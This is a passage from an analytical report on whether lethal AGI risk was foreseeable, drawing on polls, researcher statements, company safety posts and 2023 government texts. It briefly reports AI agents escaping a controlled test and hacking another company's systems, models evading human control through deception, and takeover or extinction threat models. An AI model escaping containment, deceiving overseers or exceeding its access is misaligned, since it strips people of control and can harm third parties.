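The pattern of answers is better evidence that respondents were not simply guessing. People who thought extinction from AI within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause, as one would expect if they believed their answers. YouGov's respondents rated nuclear weapons a far greater threat than aliens. People who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never did (63% versus 37%), so the concern did not come mainly from those who knew nothing about the technology. Young adults may account for part of that gap, since they were more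 worried in this poll and probably used the tools more.

The polls differ on which age groups were more worried. In YouGov's online poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Less than three months earlier, Monmouth's telephone poll had found the reverse, with 46% of people aged 18 to 34 worried and 61% of those aged 55 and over. Quinnipiac also found that the youngest adults were less likely than others to see AI as a threat. YouGov drew its sample from volunteers on its panel, whereas Monmouth used a random national sample, so the people who took part may have differed in ways that weighting did not correct. Sizeable errors in opposite directions could therefore offset each other in an overall figure near 50%.

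Some respondents also gave answers that seem inconsistent. In the academic survey, 47.9% agreed that AI "is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that humanity "will be able to control powerful AI systems". If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed with both statements. A few may have feared that people would use a controllable AI to kill everyone, but others probably agreed with statements regardless of what they said.

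Elsey and Moss checked whether respondents were hiding their real opinions, perhaps for fear of looking unhinged or naive. They asked respondents to estimate what share of Americans would think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The typical estimate was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their fears, or respondents may have overestimated how many others shared them. Either way, Americans in April 2023 seem to have known that this view was uncommon.

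Jason Jones and Steven Skiena surveyed random samples of American adults in 2021 and again in 2023. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that confidence in AI's abilities grew between the two surveys, as did opposition to giving human rights to advanced AI systems.

The polls are therefore decent evidence that roughly half of Americans would express concern about extinction from AI when asked in 2023, but poor evidence that as many had considered the question and reached a conclusion. Courts often ask what people would have expected if they had given a matter ordinary thought, and a telephone interview leaves little time for that.

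### Opinion up to autumn 2026

Later polls don't show a steady rise in the belief that AI will destroy humanity, even though AI systems improved. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In 2023, the figure was 44% in YouGov's poll and 47.9% in the academic survey. The samples and questions differed, so belief may not have fallen.

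The same poll shows that this belief had little effect on people's politics. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought AI likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. That leaves only about 2% who held the belief and named AI. This pattern resembles the spring of 2023, when many people said they were concerned but few worried from day to day.

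The September 2026 polls followed a summer of alarming news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll it describes, 69% of 1,277 adults had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

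Politico and the pollster Public First found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) covered the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but that headline goes further than the poll's question, since a person can see a moderate risk in AI without being terrified of it.

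Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports the highest figure, with 73% of Americans very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the sample as 1,202 people.

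The 27-point difference between YouGov's 46% in April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% is not a reliable measure of rising concern, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten human survival, which is easier to be concerned about. Monmouth's January 2023 question is closer to Quinnipiac's, and 55% were worried then. That comparison suggests a rise of about 18 points, though it is still between different pollsters with slightly different wording.

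It isn't clear how much of the rise came from the events of the summer. Answers to two questions that pollsters had asked before changed very little. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Neither question was about human survival, and the news may have had more effect on opinions about that.

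Pollsters in 2026 also asked whether people worried more about AI acting on its own or about people misusing it, a question missing from the 2023 polls. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried about AI harming people on its own, but that even more worried about misuse. Many of the people who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race may also have been picturing a human enemy using AI, so a company could not infer from their answers that the public expected its own system to escape control.

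By October 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* told reporters that his main worry was losing his job.

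## Signed statements and public dissent among researchers

Surveys and forecasting tournaments mostly keep their participants anonymous, but in 2023 many researchers also gave their opinions under their own names. This matters in a lawsuit because a court can ask what a particular person knew and when. Two statements warning about advanced AI appeared that spring. By July, sceptics had responded with an open letter, several articles and a public debate.

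### The March letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, dated 22 March and released about a week later, asked AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to agree on safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

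Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and engineers from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Mila, Bengio's institute, confirmed his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

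Some names on the letter were fake. Someone shared it on social media before FLI was ready to check signatures, and pranksters added Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who said he did not support the letter. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that a rapper's name appeared at the top of the list, and that several people who worked in AI did not trust any of it. FLI stopped displaying new names until its checks caught up.

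The total number of signatures on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pause letter is uncertain. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) gives more than 30,000 by September, and the letter's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. But Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, counted over 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication. The higher figure may include signatures that FLI had not yet checked.

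Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know why people had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. They emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person had not read the whole letter. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a pause, but they all thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted companies, regulators or the public to notice.

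Only a few of the interviewed signers shared the March letter's concern about human survival. Many cared more about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. The sample was small, and the paper was written for a course and was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them. Even so, the interviews show that signing the letter is weak evidence that the signer feared extinction.

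Some of the interviewees expected people to use AI to kill, which would not require AGI. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, worried about "toxic agents that could kill large amounts of people". Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about countries adapting AI models for war.

### The May statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter text on 30 May. Its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because it wanted everyone to know how many experts took those risks seriously.

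This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also names signatories who wrote standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, a scientist who had worked on every version of GPT up to that time. No leader of Meta had signed.

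The press release is safer evidence for claims about 2023 than the list now online, because the Center has updated the list. The online version identifies two signatories as co-founders of xAI, which was not announced until July 2023.

The press release's headline also goes further than the statement. It describes the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which could mean that the two are equally likely or equally bad. The signatories agreed only that both deserve priority.

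The statement asked for nothing specific, so a chief executive could sign it and keep building more powerful systems. That makes the signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei especially useful to a plaintiff, because none of them could easily say later that he had never considered that AI could cause human death.

### What the signatories committed themselves to

Neither text covers all four claims about AGI and human death.

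| Claim | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| AGI can be built | Implied | Not mentioned |
| Current methods, or extensions of them, could get there | Suggested | Not mentioned |
| Such a system could kill people | Not stated | Stated about AI in general |
| The chance of that is more than negligible | Implied for "profound risks", not for deaths | Implied, with no probability or date |

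The March letter asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which makes little sense unless such minds are possible. The letter also calls for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4. This suggests that enlarging existing systems is dangerous, which is close to the claim about current methods. FLI is more explicit in its answers to questions, where it assumes that AGI is possible and will come "sooner than many expected", but it says those answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

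The letter warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" but does not say that AI could kill anyone, and a signatory could have had mass unemployment in mind. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* reports that the letter suggested super-intelligent AI posed an "existential risk", but that phrase appears only in the titles of works the letter cites.

By contrast, signatories of the May statement accepted that AI could kill everyone and that the risk was worth acting on, though someone could think that even a very small risk would justify action when so much is at stake. The statement refers to "AI" rather than AGI, so someone who feared that terrorists would use a specialised biological model to design a virus could also have signed it.

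Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both texts. They came closer than most to publicly endorsing all four claims, although Barto's reasons for signing in March included concerns about propaganda and poor engineering.

Some signatories also gave their own estimates of the risk. In July 2023, Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. That October, Amodei said in a podcast interview that there might be a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Both estimates included outcomes short of extinction. They were well above the 5% median that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts that autumn gave for an extremely bad outcome. The best-known people giving warnings were therefore probably more worried than the typical researcher.

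### Doubts that AGI was near or would be deadly

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He argued that large language models could not plan and did not understand the physical world, so AGI would need a different design. On the day of the May statement he wrote that it was premature to discuss making human-level AI safe before anyone had a basic design for even "dog-level" AI.

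He also disputed that AGI would be lethal once it existed. People want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, he said, but a machine can be intelligent without any such desire, and engineers would choose its goals and build in limits. In his argument about language models, he disputed only that AGI was close.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued in 2015 that the danger was too distant to worry about. He compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which left open that the problem might become real one day. In June 2023 he went further and said that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Later that year he accused some large technology companies of spreading that fear to obtain rules that would hinder their open-source competitors. He may have been right about their motives,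 but the danger could still be real.

A group of European machine-learning researchers, including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter, also doubted that AGI deserved so much attention. In a June article for The Conversation, they called AI that surpasses humans at every task "an even more speculative concept than general AI".

BCS, the British professional body for computing (formerly the British Computer Society), began inviting signatures for an open letter on 7 June and had gathered more than 1,300 by July. BCS's *The future of AI* says that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about its development and use. The signatories included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, according to UKTN's *AI won't be 'evil robot overlords', says BCS chief* (2023).

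The BCS letter contradicts the May statement about extinction. But it does not address whether AI could kill one person or a thousand, and its "if" leaves open what would happen if the wrong decisions were made. A defendant could use the letter to show that many professionals rejected the prospect of human extinction, but it would help little against a claim over a smaller number of deaths.

The two sides met in Toronto in June at one of the Munk Debates, a series of public events. Bengio and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so the sceptics won even though most of the audience still disagreed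 with them. The vote measured the opinions of people who had chosen to attend, not those of researchers.

### Doubts about priorities

Other critics objected mainly to the attention extinction was receiving. The March letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. In a reply published through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the four accused the letter of ignoring harms already happening, such as worker exploitation, the taking of data without permission and the spread of synthetic media.

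Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes similar complaints from other researchers whose work the letter cited. One was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose research argued that existing AI could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Although she was criticising the letter, her argument made large numbers of deaths easier to foresee, because they would not depend on AGI.

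Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, called for attention to present problems rather than "sci-fi dressed up as science". In June, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to compete to build it, which brought in investment and weakened the case for regulation. The article said this image also let a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

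Both are reasons to talk less about extinction, but neither is a reason to think it won't happen. The same editorial warns that an arms race in military AI was already raising the risk of "catastrophic conflict".

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that an influential journal should have considered the consequences of being wrong, since persuading people to ignore a real danger could be far more harmful than a few months of unnecessary worry. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, answered that dealing with current problems could also help prevent extinction, so there was no need to choose between them.

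Disagreement about priorities does not contradict a finding that a harm was foreseeable, because a foreseeable harm need not be the most urgent one. A researcher who wants other AI harms addressed first may still believe that AGI could cause human death.

The DAIR reply is harder to classify because it also calls the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. A defendant could cite that as evidence that some experts did not expect AGI. However, the reply also argues that companies have a duty to make their tools safe and should be accountable for what those tools produce, which a plaintiff could quote in response.

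Doubts about timing help a defendant more, especially in a case about a model trained in 2023, but they become less convincing as systems improve. Among the arguments made that year, only the claim that AGI would be harmless or easily controlled directly contradicts the idea that such a system could kill. LeCun was the most prominent defender of that claim.

The same person often holds several of these objections. In his 2025 survey, Field found that those who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch AI off. Forty-three per cent agreed that the risks were "generally overstated", and 42% that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77% also said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so for each of these doubts, at least 19% of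 the sample must have held it and still thought researchers should be concerned.

### What a list of signatures can show

Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and newspapers reported it. After 30 May 2023, therefore, nobody running an AI company could plausibly claim that only cranks feared this outcome. The signed statement is in some ways better evidence of what a developer should have known than a survey, because it showed publicly who held the opinion, while a survey's results might have reached only specialists.

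But a list of signatories does not show how many people the organisers asked, or how many refused. The May statement had about 350 initial signatories, equal to less than 2% of the roughly 21,800 authors whom AI Impacts identified for its 2023 survey. The signatories included philosophers, lawyers and climate scientists, so many were not among those authors.

The BCS letter has nearly four times as many names, but that doesn't show that most researchers agreed with it. BCS is a large professional body and could ask its members to sign. It described the signatories in its announcement as "technologists and thinkers", which could include many people who have never worked on AI. The March letter has more signatures than the number of authors AI Impacts found, because anyone with an internet connection could sign it.

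People who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, either. In an article for the University of California, Shani Murray quotes a researcher who had spent five or six years studying how to interpret large language models because of what they might become. He did not sign the March letter because he thought it paid too little attention to concrete dangers and practical plans. He worried that models seem reliable enough to use in critical applications when they are not. That could also lead to deaths, but concerns like his cannot be found in a list of signatures.

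For the share of researchers who held a view, the surveys remain the better evidence, in spite of their low response rates.

### Named positions by late 2026

Several people who warned in 2023 later took stronger positions. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. By August 2026, the institute listed 134,015 signatories.

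The May 2023 statement called on governments and companies to treat the danger as important. The 2025 statement put the burden of proof on developers by calling on them to stop until experts agreed that the danger was under control. Anyone could sign the 2025 statement, so its larger number of signatures is not evidence that more researchers agreed.

Hinton said on BBC radio in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within three decades. He had previously put the risk at about 10%.

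On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days and that researchers still at Anthropic backed his warning. Amodei, who in 2023 had signed a one-sentence statement that did not commit his company to any action, now called for slower development of the most advanced models. These events came too late to prove what either company knew in 2023, but they make the earlier warnings harder to dismiss as a passing reaction to ChatGPT.

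Klainerman, a mathematician, remained a sceptic after a month in which OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics and released hundreds of other manuscripts. He accepts that many of the results are correct, but considers it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone.

Klainerman's main argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still. He says existing systems improve only parts of themselves, towards goals that people have set. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but have not assembled them into a cell that sustains itself. He argues that scientific revolutions require new concepts, and that nobody has explained how a system that optimises a given objective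 would invent them. He expects people to make the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future.

LeCun does not seem to have changed his view either. In 2025, Field still cited him as the leading example of a researcher who saw effectively no risk.

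## What AI companies and governments had said

A company's own publications can show that it knew AGI was dangerous, while a survey can show only that most researchers thought so. A chief executive who wrote that a technology might kill everyone had considered the possibility, whatever the rest of the field believed.

Such statements are easy to use as evidence in American courts. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But the Federal Rules of Evidence exempt a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them, including employees' statements about matters within their job. A plaintiff could therefore quote OpenAI's blog against OpenAI without calling its author as a witness. The court would still have to decide what the statement meant, and most warnings that companies published before 2024 were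 about systems far more advanced than any they had built.

### From Altman's blog to the first posts of 2023

In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. He argued that the machine might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people need.

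Altman thought such a machine was probably "still somewhat far away" but found it hard to believe that nobody would ever build one. He wrote that researchers might be on entirely the wrong track or might be "one algorithm away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then dismiss it as distant. In the post, Altman states or implies every part of the claim about lethal AGI except that current methods could produce it. The post records what OpenAI's chief executive of 2023 believed eight years earlier, but it is not a company statement because OpenAI did not yet exist.

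OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, warned that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious. It hoped they were right, but wrote, "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential".

A defendant would stress the words "as if", since a company can prepare for a danger it doesn't expect. But OpenAI also wrote, without that qualification, that a superintelligent AGI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world". In the post, OpenAI gave no number of deaths and said that stopping AGI development forever would be neither possible nor desirable.

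Anthropic was more explicit about current methods in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It relied on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. Anthropic made a simple extrapolation from these laws that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It thought this picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, but conceded that the picture might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its judgement.

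Having published this view, Anthropic would find it harder than other companies to cite most researchers' doubts about scaling in its defence.

Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to reliably behave well, and that the results could be "catastrophic", either because systems pursued dangerous goals or because they made innocent mistakes when the stakes were high. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already nearly sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It still kept building large models because it believed useful safety research required them.

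### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for AI models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". He wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks". He didn't mention extinction, but one of his footnotes refers to the February post in which OpenAI promised to treat the risks as existential.

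According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman responded by talking about jobs, and added that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that people had a great deal of control over how they used it.

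Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was unemployment, and that Altman had not said what it was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. His answer is compatible with human extinction but also with mass disinformation, so on its own it would be weak evidence that he foresaw deaths. The 2015 post makes it harder to read the answer as a reference to jobs.

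Senator Josh Hawley asked whether OpenAI would pause development for six months. Altman replied that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within that time. He said he saw nothing that would make OpenAI afraid to train its next model, though he expected that the company would sometimes find something it didn't understand and need to stop. A defendant could cite this as a considered judgement that training the next model was safe.

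Hawley also proposed letting people sue AI companies for the harm they caused. "Can't people sue us?" Altman asked. He thought existing laws already provided standards for such suits.

### When companies named extinction and deaths

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They proposed an international inspection body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because of "the possibility of existential risk". They likened the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies and opposed requiring licences or audits for models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

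Fortune (2023) reports that Altman had elsewhere used stronger language, warning that the worst outcome of AGI could be "lights out for all of us", and that students picketing his talk in London asked why he was still building AGI. He again spoke of an "existential risk" to humanity on a visit to Abu Dhabi in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI CEO suggests global agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*.

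On 5 July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They said OpenAI had no solution for controlling such a system or "preventing it from going rogue", because its existing methods depended on people supervising the AI, and people would not be able to supervise something much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set up a team to solve the problem in four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

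OpenAI clearly acknowledged that superintelligence might cause human extinction and that there was no remedy. In a footnote, it explained that it had chosen the word "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, so it had not strictly said that AGI might cause extinction. The distinction matters less than it seems, because OpenAI had written in February that the first AGI would be only "a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would probably continue from there.

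Two later policies mention deaths on a smaller scale. In March, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives thousands of deaths as an example of the catastrophes it aims to prevent. Such catastrophes might come from misuse, such as terrorists making a biological weapon, or from a model acting against its designers' intentions. Anthropic judged that its existing models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet useful enough to an attacker to pose that risk.

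OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm many people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

By the end of 2023, both companies had written procedures for checking whether a new model could help kill large numbers of people. For an ordinary case about deaths, these policies are better evidence than the posts about superintelligence, because they cover models that the companies expected to build next, and using them as evidence doesn't require accepting a theory about machines taking over.

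### Google DeepMind and Meta

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave a numerical estimate long before any of these documents. In a 2011 interview, he described AI as his number one risk for the century. Asked about human extinction from badly made AI, he said the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. The wide range mostly reflects his uncertainty, but even 5% is a substantial risk.

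In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing AI models for "extreme risks". Their examples of scale included tens of thousands of deaths. They were concerned that people could misuse a model and that a model could use its abilities to cause harm on its own. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction a few days later.

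Meta's representatives mostly dismissed the danger. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, told journalists in June 2023 that the fear of AI threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". In July, when Meta released its language model Llama 2 for others to download and modify, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called current models "quite stupid" and said that the existential warnings were about systems that did not yet exist, though he did not say that nobody could ever build one.

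A public denial proves that a company had heard the warning, but it also supports a claim that the company honestly disbelieved it. Compared with a plaintiff suing OpenAI, one suing Meta would therefore have had to rely more on what other developers and researchers believed, and argue that Meta should have believed it too.

### Governments in autumn 2023

Three government texts came out within eight days, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the summit, "frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the time.

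| Text | Misuse | Loss of human control | AGI or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper on frontier AI, with annexes, 25 October | AI could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks | Many experts think it very unlikely, and many think it a real possibility | An annex finds too little evidence to rule out an existential threat |
| US executive order on AI, 30 October | Models might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Models might evade human control through deception | Mentions neither |
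| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | "Deliberate" catastrophic harm, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Unintentional" catastrophic harm, including problems of control | Mentions neither |

Of the three papers, only the British one directly addresses whether AI might end humanity. Officials reported a disagreement among experts and did not try to settle it. The annex, by the Government Office for Science, adds that many experts considered an existential threat very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. "Cannot rule out" is a weak finding, because it is also true of many dangers that nobody takes precautions against. According to a separate annex on the period to 2025, generative AI would probably amplify existing risks more than create new ones.

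President Biden's order had legal force and directed the government to collect safety information from companies developing models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health and safety. Until officials set a more precise threshold, this requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order described weapons and deception as things a model might make possible, so it did not claim that any existing system was lethal. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

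The European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that the most advanced models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This is the broadest agreement on a stated claim from 2023, but the claim is modest. Diplomats negotiate such texts until every government can accept them, and "catastrophic" could mean a pandemic to one signatory and a power grid collapse to another. The text doesn't specify how likely the harm was or state that people would die.

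The governments had consulted the same companies and researchers whose warnings were already public, so these texts are not fully independent evidence of the danger. They are better evidence of how far the warnings had spread. Because they came out late in 2023, a developer who trained a model that December could not have missed them, but they are not evidence of what anyone knew that spring.

### Marketing, lobbying and knowledge

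Many critics thought the companies were using talk of extinction for their own ends. The Decoder, reporting on OpenAI's new Superalignment team, mentioned growing criticism that such scenarios were meant to distract. The Star Herald quoted a critic at the time of Altman's testimony who called the fear "very unfounded" and "a distraction from all the concerns we're dealing with right now". Talk of extinction might also work as advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world could attract investors.

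The suspicion of lobbying rests on Altman's request that the Senate consider licensing, since a licence that only rich companies can obtain protects them from new competitors. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models, so an attack on small firms is a poor explanation, but its proposal would still have burdened anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI.

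Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's February post to an imaginary statement in which the oil company ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once the threat becomes real. An environmentalist might be pleased but still wonder why the company was drilling. The comparison casts doubt on OpenAI's promises but little doubt on its awareness of the problem, because an oil company that published such a statement could not later claim ignorance of climate change, even if its public relations department wrote it.

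A commercial motive makes a company's warning weaker evidence that the danger is real, since the company might have exaggerated. It casts much less doubt on whether the company knew that the danger had been seriously proposed. Executives may have heard the arguments and repeated them without believing them. A company could argue this in court, but it would then have to explain why it had told senators, investors and the scientists it was recruiting something it did not believe.

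Altman's Senate testimony is some evidence against the theory that he brought up extinction only to influence lawmakers. The hearing was the obvious place to use that tactic, and Blumenthal had just read Altman's most alarming sentence aloud, but Altman talked about jobs instead. Marcus, who disagreed with Altman about much else, was sitting next to him and told the committee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent." A witness's manner is weak evidence, though, and someone can be sincere and also see that a new rule would help his company.

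The 2015 post is harder to explain as lobbying for OpenAI, because he wrote it before the company existed. But he co-founded OpenAI later that year, so the post may have helped him attract people and money.

If a company's published warnings are the best evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to publish fewer of them. OpenAI, which explained the danger at length, would be easier to sue than a competitor that kept quiet. This is a good reason for lawmakers to protect candour or require disclosure from every company, but it doesn't change what OpenAI and Anthropic knew in 2023.

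### The same companies after 2023

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year plan, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". When Altman next testified to the Senate, in May 2025, the hearing was about beating China in AI, and he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American companies, according to Fortune (2025).

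Amodei, by contrast, became more insistent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems were mature enough to use it. By then, Axios reports, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Altman said he agreed.

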